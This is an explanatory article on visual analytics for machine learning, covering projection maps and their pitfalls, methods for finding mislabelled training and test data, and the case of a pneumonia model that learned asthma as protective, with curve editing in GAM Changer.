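# Visual tools for understanding AI decisions and finding anomalies in them

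## What visual tools show, and to whom

A visual tool for AI is software that displays some aspect of an AI system so that a person can inspect it. Most are interactive, so the user can select points, filter cases, or click a mark to open the image or text behind it. The research field that builds them is called visual analytics, or VIS4ML (visualization for machine learning). It overlaps with explainable AI, the wider effort to account for what models do.

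People want these tools because reading a modern AI model's code will not tell them why it refused a particular loan. Training sets the model's many adjustable numbers from examples, and nobody writes its rules by hand. People use displays to understand such decisions and to find anomalies. An anomaly is a pattern in an AI system's data, behaviour or reasons that departs from what a knowledgeable person expects and needs explaining. It may be harmless. Because the definition depends on what somebody expects, a doctor may see an anomaly in a chart that an engineer would overlook.

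### Five things a tool can display

Data is the simplest thing to display. *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), includes a scatterplot of thousands of clothing items from online shops. A model had sorted the items into 14 types and was right only 61% of the time. Each type has its own colour, so an expert who sees a red dot among purple ones can tell that the item is probably mislabelled.

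This plot is a projection, a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional data that tries to keep similar items close together. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space. A flat map can't preserve all the distances between such points. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) warn in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* that t-SNE, a popular projection method, can produce structure that the data do not contain unless properly tuned. A cluster on the map is therefore a reason to examine the original items.

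Tools can also display a model's outputs. *Towards better analysis of machine learning models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes Squares, which draws each case as a small box, solid if the model classified it correctly and striped if not. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) describes LLM Comparator, which shows the responses of two language models side by side, many at a time.

The reasons for a model's output are harder to show. An account of those reasons is called an explanation. It is local if it covers one case, such as one refused loan, and global if it covers the whole model, such as the general effect of income on its loan decisions. A common local explanation for images is the heatmap, an overlay that colours each region by its estimated influence on the output. On a chest X-ray, a red patch might mark the area that most raised the model's estimate of pneumonia. The influence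 is always an estimate, and there are several ways to compute it.

A tool can also display a model's internal activity. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and each input produces its own pattern of values in each layer. Liu and colleagues reproduce a projection of these patterns for handwritten digits. After training, the digits form well-separated groups, and many of the misclassified ones appear as outliers among digits of another class. One is a 3 that looks very much like some of the 5s.

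Finally, a tool can display the record of a system that acts over many steps. Subramonyam and Hullman cite DQNViz, which charts the moves of a program learning the video game Breakout. Over 25,000 steps, the program spent 31% moving the paddle left and 47% moving it right without these moves helping to earn any reward. For an agent built on a language model, the record is a transcript of its messages, reasoning text, tool calls and their results.

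### What designers, implementers and end users need

Designers build a model. Implementers deploy and monitor it. End users act on its output, like doctors, or are affected by it, like patients.

According to a table in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), developers have high technical knowledge and low domain knowledge, while the reverse is true of doctors and bankers. This affects who can find faults. A developer can trace a strange pattern to its cause inside the model but may not recognise it as strange, while a doctor who would recognise it has no means of tracing it. Developers get most from global explanations and displays of internal activity, because they have to debug behaviour across all inputs.

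Implementers need to know when a working system stops working. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes engineers and managers who use explanations to keep a system reliable, troubleshoot unexpected behaviour and justify outputs to customers. The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal requirement. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. They must also stay aware of overreliance, the habit of accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong and the person could have known better. The rules apply to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to recent changes in the Act from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

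An end user usually has one case and little time. *GFGE* (2026) points out that someone affected by a decision may ask why it came out as it did or what could change it. A local explanation suits both questions. Current practice also serves end users worst. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about generative AI. It found that 28% of end users said present transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The survey covered everything from disclosure labels to independent audits, so charts were only a small part of what respondents judged.

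Still, the charts themselves can be hard to understand. The beeswarm plot, a widely used global display, uses position and colour to show four things at once: how important each input is, which way it pushes the prediction, how strongly, and where most of the cases lie. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without a written account by a language model. With the text, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust 0.26 points higher. The experiment did not test whether they read the charts more accurately, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

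### Why one score is not enough

Developers often sum up a model with one number, its accuracy, which is the share of test cases it gets right. For example, a hypothetical model that sorts photographs of parcels into damaged and undamaged gets 950 of 1,000 test photographs right, so its accuracy is 95%. But 900 of the photographs come from a new camera and 100 from an old one.

| Photographs | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | |
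|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | ███████████████████ |
| New camera | 900 | 891 | 99% | ████████████████████ |
| Old camera | 100 | 59 | 59% | ████████████ |

A subgroup is a part of the data that shares some property, here the camera, and on which performance is measured separately. The old camera took a tenth of the photographs but accounted for 41 of the 50 errors. The model is 59% accurate on that camera's photographs, and a coin toss would do nearly as well if damaged and undamaged parcels were equally common in them. A customer whose parcels all pass under the old camera gets this 59% accuracy, regardless of the advertised figure.

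The bars have weaknesses too. With 100 cases, chance alone could shift the 59% by about ten points either way, and a bar based on ten cases would mean very little. The bars also require a record of which camera took each picture. Without that record, a projection might still help, since the old camera's pictures could cluster in one corner of the map, with most of the errors among them.

### Noticing, explaining, testing, correcting

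Liu and colleagues divide experts' work with such displays into understanding, diagnosis and refinement. Treating testing as a separate step is helpful and makes the work a four-step loop.

In the parcel example, the makers notice the problem when they see the short bar. To explain it, they guess at a cause. The old camera's pictures may be too dark, or that camera may hang over the belt for soft packages and the model may get those wrong. To test the first guess, the makers can darken some of the new camera's pictures and run the model again. If accuracy falls towards 59%, darkness is probably the cause, and they might correct the problem by adding dark pictures to the training data. If accuracy stays near 99%, they need another guess. After any correction, they should redraw every bar, because a fix for one subgroup can make the model worse on another.

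Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, built a prototype for the testing step. The user types an observation about an explanation chart, a language model rewrites it as a checkable claim, and the program draws a second chart to test that claim. In their example, a user looks at a scatterplot and concludes that blood pressure raises the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients. The program restates this as the claim that more patients have a positive contribution from blood pressure than a negative one, and the second chart clearly shows that they do not. In an online trial with 25 people, participants who had missed an error in the first chart caught it only 56% of the time after seeing the second.

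The restated blood-pressure claim hardly needs a chart, because it compares two counts that a program can compute. More generally, an automatic test works as well as a picture, and often better, whenever someone can state the fault in advance. "Raise an alarm if accuracy for any camera drops below 90%" takes a few lines of code and can run every night. Automatic search can also check more subgroups than anyone could look through. Twenty yes-or-no properties, taken two at a time, already define 760 subgroups. Some of these will look bad by luck, so the search needs a statistical correction.

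Visual tools are worth using when nobody yet knows what to look for, or when judging a pattern takes knowledge that no one has written into a rule. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, likewise recommends them where fully automated methods fall short or do not suit the problem. Once someone has found a fault by eye, they can write an automatic test for it.

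### The research field in numbers

Chatzimparmpas also gives the best available count of visualization techniques in the field, in an overview of 542 from peer-reviewed papers. One technique can fall into several categories, so the category counts overlap.

| Category | Techniques | Share of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves understanding or explanation | 314 | 58% |
| Serves outlier detection | 174 | 32% |
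| Serves debugging or diagnosis | 129 | 24% |
| Aimed at practitioners and domain experts | 424 | 78% |
| Aimed at AI experts | 204 | 38% |
| Aimed at developers | 113 | 21% |
| Aimed at beginners | 104 | 19% |
| Not evaluated by users | 196 | 36% |

The data come from *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024), whose data collection ended in September 2023, so the count excludes newer tools for language-model agents. The tools are far more often meant for understanding than for debugging. Beginners are the least common audience, and implementers are also poorly served. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 papers from IEEE VIS, the field's main conference. Of these, 64.1% dealt with developing a model, only 20.1% with a model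 in use, and the rest with both.

The 196 techniques without user evaluation are some improvement on the 2020 edition of the survey, where the share was 51%. Some of them may have been tested on benchmarks without human participants. Explainable AI as a whole seems to do much worse. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and confirmed a study with human participants in 128, or 0.7%. Their search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts and must have missed some, but they note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

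An evaluation may also be too weak to show much. Subramonyam and Hullman read 52 VIS4ML papers closely and found that all of them relied on case studies, in which a few people, sometimes hypothetical, work through an example with the tool. In several papers, the experts who had advised on the design also judged the result, and in three the authors served as their own experts. The data were also mostly familiar. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, appears in 57 of the 542 papers in the larger survey. Researchers know these collections thoroughly, and finding a known pattern in one of them doesn't show that a tool would find an unknown pattern elsewhere.

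Of the 52 papers Subramonyam and Hullman surveyed, only 8 measured how well users performed, and 19 reported any effect on the model or the process of building it. Xing and colleagues are more positive. In their sample, 60.3% of papers report concrete actions that users took through the tool, and they see "unequivocal evidence" of its merits. The two surveys differ less than this suggests, because 27 of Subramonyam and Hullman's papers also describe an action that somebody carried out. But a person can change a model without improving it, and most of the papers didn't measure whether the changes helped.

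Subramonyam and Hullman object to papers that make a general claim from one success, not to case studies themselves, which are a normal way to explore a new design. One success proves that a tool can help, but showing that it helps on average would take many more cases and a comparison with how well the same experts do without it.

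## Mislabelled images in well-known datasets

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 very small colour photographs in ten classes, among them cats, frogs and trucks. Researchers have used it since 2009 to train and compare image classifiers. In 2017 a team at Google opened it in Facets, their new tool for looking through training data, and found a frog labelled as a cat.

*Facets* (Wexler, 2017) describes a display that exposed a mislabelled image. The tool draws thousands of items as thumbnails, which the user can sort by any two of their properties. The team put the stated labels in rows and a model's predicted labels in columns, making a ten-by-ten grid with the correct predictions along the diagonal. One cell off the diagonal held the images labelled as cats that the model had classified as frogs. These were a small share of all the images labelled as cats, few enough to look at one by one,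 and one of them showed a frog. The model had classified this photograph correctly, but its accuracy score had counted the answer as a mistake.

A second display in Facets charts each column of the training and test data together. In census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, it showed that the test labels ended in a full stop and the training labels did not. A program would treat the two spellings as different answers and score the model wrongly.

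The grid works well for ten classes, but ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000, so its grid would have a million cells. A reviewer would need a way to decide which photographs to open first.

### Choosing what to show

Confident learning is one way to find mislabelled images. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang built it from several older ideas (*Confident Learning*, 2019). It starts with the probabilities that a classifier gives to each class for each image. The classifier must not have trained on the image it is predicting, because a network can memorise a wrong label. The usual solution is to split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate until every image has a prediction.

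The method then computes a threshold for each class. For dogs, this is the average probability the model gives to "dog" over all the images labelled as dogs. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes, and an image labelled as a fox gets 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Since 0.9 is above the dog threshold, the method counts the image as a probable dog and flags its label. (If several classes pass their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one.) Another image labelled as a fox gets 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox. Dog is still the most probable class, so the Facets grid would place this image among the foxes mistaken for dogs. But 0.7 is below the dog threshold, so confident learning doesn't flag it. Each class has its own threshold because many models tend to give higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

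Reviewers can check the flagged items in order of margin, starting with the lowest. The margin is the probability of the stated label minus the highest probability of any other label. The first fox has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it comes up early.

Counting the flagged images for each pair of classes can also reveal faults in the list of classes. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled as the broader class "projectile". It also found two separate classes for the same garment, the maillot. Fixing such faults means redefining the classes, since correcting individual images won't help.

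Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends on an image's true class and not on the particular image. It is reasonable to assume that a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurred leopard is surely also more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than a sharp one. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10 the errors flagged by confident learning did not match well with those that people recognise.

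*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) maps the items in a dataset using a model's predictions during training. A model usually goes through its training data several times. After each round, the method records the probability that the model gives to each item's stated label. The mean of these probabilities sets the item's height on the map, and their spread (the standard deviation) sets its horizontal position.

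If an item's stated label gets 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in three rounds, the mean is 0.4 / 3 = 0.133. The three values differ from the mean by −0.033, 0.067 and −0.033, and the square root of the average squared difference is 0.047. The table shows this item alongside two others.

| Probability of the stated label, rounds 1 to 3 | Mean | Spread | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.940 | 0.029 | Top left: easy to learn |
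| 0.20, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.294 | Right: ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.047 | Bottom left: hard to learn |

The last item is the one that may be mislabelled, because the model gave its stated label a low probability in every round of training, even though each round pushed the model towards that label.

Swayamdipta and colleagues tried this on text, though it would work with any classifier that outputs probabilities. One of their datasets, WinoGrande, asks which of two names fits a gap in a sentence. One hard-to-learn item contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting and asks who was careless. The dataset gives the answer as Amy, when it should be Cynthia.

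*Dataset Cartography* tested whether its map could reveal wrong labels by flipping 1% of WinoGrande's labels and training the model again. The flipped items moved towards the bottom of the map. The paper then fitted a simple detector to the mean probability that the model gave each stated label during training, and ran it on the original data. Two authors relabelled a sample without seeing the stated labels. Of the items the detector had flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. The samples were small, and "ambiguous" is a weaker finding than "wrong", but the gap is large. Since the detector needed only the mean, a list sorted by it would work as well as the map for finding wrong labels. The map's second axis helps separate the items on which the model's predictions vary during training.

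### Errors in ten test sets

A wrong label in training data may teach a model something false, and a wrong label in test data distorts the measurement of the model's performance. Researchers had paid less attention to errors in test data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular datasets, then had people check them.

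The checkers were paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each saw the item, along with clear examples of the stated class and of the class that the method suggested. They could choose the stated label, the suggested one, both or neither. Five workers judged each item independently, and the stated label counted as an error if fewer than three supported it. For the two largest datasets, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a sample.

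| Dataset | Content | Items checked | Real errors | Share of checked items | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
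| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. On average, 51% of the flagged items were real errors, but the share ranged from 15% to 90% across datasets. Deleting every flagged digit from MNIST would have removed 85 correctly labelled images along with 15 mislabelled ones.

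These rates are lower bounds, because nobody had checked the items the method did not flag. For ImageNet, experts reviewed about 1,900 flagged and unflagged images, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' five. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged images make up 89% of the collection, so the true error rate is nearer 20%, and a review of only the flagged images would miss roughly seven in ten errors. Most of the errors in unflagged images are mild, however. Both labels applied to 9.1% of the unflagged images, for instance because the photograph showed two objects, and only 3.2% clearly belonged to the other class.

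When Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 ImageNet models with corrected labels, the ranking on the whole test set hardly changed. It changed sharply only on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. The researchers propose that large models learn the annotators' habits. If annotators often label missiles as "projectile", a model that makes the same mistake scores higher against the original labels.

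The way the images were chosen may have contributed to this reversal. A network called ResNet-50 supplied the probabilities for flagging, and an image entered the set of 1,428 only if workers preferred the label those probabilities suggested. This favours models similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place. But this alone would not put ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50, so the larger models probably did pick up some labelling habits. The two would switch places on a whole test set only if correctable errors made up about 9% of it, compared with 2.9% in ImageNet, though a company's own hastily labelled data could easily contain that many.

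### How a map can create or hide a cluster

People often use a projection to explore a new dataset because it needs neither labels nor a trained classifier. Scatterplots and projections appear in 294 of the 542 techniques that Chatzimparmpas counted. For images and text, a neural network first converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The projection then flattens the embeddings into a map, where a mislabelled item should appear as a dot coloured differently from those around it, as in the clothing scatterplot. Researchers also map the recorded actions of AI agents this way.

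Whether the dot belongs there depends on how the map was made. As Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) explain in *t-viSNE*, t-SNE first turns the distances in the original data into probabilities p that two items are neighbours. It sets each item's reach separately, shorter in crowded regions and longer in sparse ones, guided by a user setting called perplexity. It then places the items on a plane and computes probabilities q from their distances there. It moves the points a little at a time to reduce the total mismatch, which is the sum of p × log(p / q) over all pairs.

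A pair with a tiny p contributes almost nothing to the sum, so t-SNE strongly favours keeping neighbours together but barely constrains how far apart dissimilar items end up. The gap between two clusters therefore means little. Because each item has its own reach, dense and sparse groups can come out the same size. In one example, three artificial groups of different density look nearly identical on the t-SNE map, and two of them lie so close together that a reader could mistake them for one. t-SNE can also produce clusters from random input.

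The t-viSNE tool lets users check a map in several ways. It computes 500 maps with different settings and shows 25 varied ones, so a cluster that appears in only one of them is suspect. It colours the points by their original density, which separates the two merged groups in the example, and enlarges points that still fit badly when the algorithm stops. It also measures how well the map preserves neighbourhoods. If three of an item's five nearest neighbours on the map are also among its five nearest in the data, the two sets contain seven different items in total, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. The tool does not check for clusters that arise from random input, which its makers left for later work.

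Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared t-viSNE with Google's Embedding Projector in a study of 28 people, 14 on each tool. In one task, participants had to say which of two groups of breast cancer cases was denser in the original data. Most t-viSNE users correctly chose the benign cases, while most Embedding Projector users chose the malignant ones, which look denser on the map alone. t-viSNE's advantage is not surprising, because the tasks came from the list of known t-SNE pitfalls it was built to address, but the study does show that people using a standard tool misread the map.

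Developers of newer tools have concentrated on speed and convenience. The Facets code is archived and has not changed since May 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple tool of the same name that does much of the same work for far larger collections. A user drags a file into a web browser, and the tool computes embeddings, projects them with UMAP (a method similar to t-SNE), and names the clusters. It draws 4 million points smoothly on a laptop. Selecting a bar in a chart, such as one country in a set of 196,630 wine reviews, filters the map. Users can also search for the items most similar to any chosen one, which is a sensible next step after finding a dot of the wrong colour. However, none of the tool's eight listed features measures how faithful the map is, and its makers have not yet run a user study.

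Maps can also help before images are labelled. *VILOD*, a master's thesis (Holm, 2025), combines a t-SNE map with displays of a model's uncertainty so that a person can choose which images to label next for an object detector. The results were competitive with automatic selection of the most uncertain images, and a strategy that used all the displays together produced the best final model, but the thesis tested only three use cases, which is weak evidence for a general advantage.

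### Unusual items that are correct

All these methods flag items that are unusual according to a model or that lie among items with different labels, but such items may be labelled correctly. For example, confident learning flagged a photograph in the class "airplane" that shows a runway through the cockpit window. The label is right, and the picture is valuable because so few others show an aeroplane from inside.

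Deleting correctly labelled images that only look like mistakes would make a narrow dataset narrower. Google Research's *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* describes more than 115,000 sketches of shoes from an online drawing game. Most looked like sneakers, and a network trained on them learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. Such a network doesn't recognise a high heel as a shoe, so the correct label looks like a mistake, even though the dataset needs more high heels.

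In *HardVis*, Chatzimparmpas, Paulovich and Kerren (2022) present a tool for tables of numbers that makes the user look at items before deleting them. They class an item as safe if four or five of its five nearest neighbours share its label, borderline if two or three do, rare if one does, and an outlier if none does. They warn against treating outliers as noise. The frog labelled as a cat could well be an outlier by this rule, but so could a real cat that resembles the frogs, and the user cannot tell them apart by counting neighbours.

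The main example is a hypothetical hospital analyst with 699 breast cancer cases. A standard cleaning algorithm flags cases for deletion, and she inspects them in groups. Seven cases labelled benign lie deep among the malignant ones with nothing to explain their label, so she reports them to the doctors and then removes them. Another seven form a bridge between the two classes, and she keeps them because a model needs such cases to learn where the boundary is. Errors on the test cases fall from ten to six, and missed cancers fall from four to none. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the tool shows the test results after every step and a user can tune the data to fit them.

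In their work on dataset cartography, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested them on similar questions from an independent source. The most ambiguous third gave 87.6% accuracy and the hardest third 87.2%, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the whole dataset. So the hard region of the map, where wrong labels gather, also holds some of the most useful items. Easy items are also necessary, since a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% did no better than chance until the researchers replaced a tenth of that set with easy items.

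Deleting the suspect labels also had little benefit in this case. The detector flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 items, and retraining without those labels made no large difference in early trials.

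## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

A model can also learn something dangerous from accurate data. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model on the hospital records of pneumonia patients. The records of who had died were accurate, and one model learned from them that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

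The project aimed to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the asthma pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

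The researchers noticed the pattern because one of their methods produced readable rules. The most accurate method was a neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets. Logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

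The researchers still chose logistic regression for real patients. They assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have discovered this by reading its weights. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

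### Reading an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalized additive model, or GAM. It has this form:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not), E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and x1 to xk are the inputs, such as age and temperature. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows how much each value of one input adds to or subtracts from the prediction. The constant b0 sets the baseline. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because the sum of the curves can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

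In logistic regression every f is a straight line, but in an additive model it can bend, so the risk can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. A reader finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and checks the curve's height there. The average height over the training patients is zero, so a height above zero raises the predicted risk and one below zero lowers it. The model uses age only by adding this height, so the curve shows the exact effect of age on the prediction.

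Suppose a patient's baseline and other terms add up to log odds of −1.2, which gives a predicted risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. If the patient has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3, the total falls to −1.5 and the risk to 18%. A hospital that used 20% as its cutoff for admission would send the patient home because of that one term. The same −0.3 makes less difference to a patient at lower risk, reducing 10% to 7.6%, so a reader can't translate heights on the graph directly into percentage points.

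The dataset covered 14,199 patients with 46 inputs, and about 11% of them died. The additive model had an AUC of 0.854, or 0.857 with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs. Each of these terms appears as a coloured grid instead of a curve. Logistic regression reached 0.843 and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 0.846. These gaps are small, but they show that using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

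### Other curves that looked wrong

The fears of the 1990s researchers were justified. Two more curves showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain. Nobody had recognised either pattern in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the cause is earlier and more aggressive care, but they left this for others to investigate.

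Some strange shapes in the model's curves came from the way hospitals kept their records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records listed a heart rate of 0 for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured. Similarly, a value of 0 on a blood test for kidney function lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who seem healthy.

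The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop after 100. Many patients would have retired at about 65, which might have changed their insurance and how soon they saw a doctor, and doctors may treat people over 85 differently. To see which details were reliable, the researchers trained the model on 100 random resamples of the data and drew error bars from the variation. The bars were fairly tight around 67 and wider from 86 upwards, so the jump at 86 may be an accident of the sample. The drop after 100 probably is an accident, since very few patients were that old.

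Less readable models can have the same fault. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) trained a random forest and XGBoost, another popular tree-based model, on the pneumonia data. Both predicted the same drop in risk after 100, but neither has a curve where a doctor would notice it.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) examines the effects of using memorable numbers in clinical guidelines. Two standard severity scores, for example, have a cut-off at a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL. If patients would benefit from treatment at 3.0, those between 3.0 and 3.5 run an avoidable risk, and a risk curve may show a bump there. According to a summary on HealthManagement.org, *hidden risk from round numbers in clinical decisions*, older intensive care data had jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 that smoothed out in later years. Ageing has not changed in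 that time, so the jumps more likely came from medical habits.

### Editing the curves of a sepsis model

A doctor who finds a dangerous curve needs a way to change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a browser tool that lets people redraw shape functions with a mouse. The main example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team had trained it on data from 26,564 children, using 83 keywords from the description of why each child came in and seven measurements, such as temperature. Its AUC was 0.865.

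The model predicted whether a child received treatment for sepsis rather than whether the child had it. Its "risk" therefore partly reflects how doctors at one hospital tended to treat patients, and a dip in a curve may mean only that they were less likely to treat.

The physician opened the model with a sample of 5,000 children and discussed each change with three researchers on a video call. The temperature curve came first because it had the most influence. It was roughly U-shaped, as it should be, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. Three details made no medical sense:

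- The risk peaked at about 96°F (35.6°C), although a child at 96°F is in no more danger than one at 95°F. The physician drew a straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F, which removed the peak.
- The risk was level from 100°F to 104°F except for a dip between 103°F and 104°F (39.4°C to 40°C). Doctors may have waited to see whether medicine brought the fever down, which would have delayed treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were.
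- From 104°F to 105.5°F the curve had many small dips. The physician used a tool that makes a stretch of curve rise steadily while changing it as little as possible.

The last tool averages neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order. If 30 children at one temperature have a score of 0.5 and 10 children at the next have 0.3, both scores become 0.45, the average weighted by the number of children.

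For breathing rate, the physician again chose this tool over a straight line, which would have erased a useful level stretch in the curve at moderately fast rates. These rates are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma who probably don't need sepsis treatment. For blood pressure, the physician raised the predicted risk at very low readings, even though many of these were probably measurement errors, and kept a sudden rise at very high ones, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms the greater danger in some other settings, such as prostate cancer screening.

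### Safeguards against harmful edits

After every edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the edited part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. The narrower figures matter more because errors in a small group barely change overall accuracy. When the team flattened the pneumonia model's age curve above 100, the edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample. The model then wrongly predicted death for two of them, or 7% of the group, but its overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004.

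Another panel compares the affected patients with everyone else on every other input and lists the largest differences first. In this case it showed that the 28 patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. The tool also saves each edit with a note explaining the reasons for it, lets users undo any edit, and requires them to confirm every edit before saving the model.

Wang and colleagues admit that none of this stops a careless or malicious user. They also tested the tool with seven data scientists, who worked with a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they were not a neutral audience, because they had volunteered through the message board of a library for additive models. Their disagreement about how the model treated debt is more informative. It scored applicants with almost no debt lower than applicants with a little. Five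 participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another of the five refused to change it without asking a finance expert. One participant who made the edit also worried that anyone behind the model could now add whatever relationship they wanted.

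### Removing a pattern that may be true

The team also deleted the asthma term from the pneumonia model, so asthma neither raises nor lowers a patient's predicted risk. Measured accuracy can't be used to judge this edit, because the patients in the test data received the same intensive care as those in the training data. A model that rates asthma as protective predicts their deaths better, so an edit that makes the model safer can lower its measured accuracy.

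The right height for the asthma term depends on what would happen to these patients without special treatment, and the records don't contain that. Faster admission may not fully explain their survival. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that, among people with severe sepsis in intensive care, 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pools studies of COVID-19 in Spain and reports 27% lower odds of death for hospital patients with asthma. All these patients were already in hospital, although those with asthma may have arrived sooner or less ill.

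People with asthma are two to three times as likely to develop pneumonia, according to *Trends in asthma and pneumonia-related mortality in the United States*. This made the learned rule look absurd, although asthma may raise the risk of catching pneumonia without raising the risk of dying from it. Deleting the term is still a sensible precaution, because nobody has shown that these patients would do well at home. But it can also lead to unnecessary admissions, which can harm patients because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, hospitals are dangerous places, especially for people with weak immune systems.

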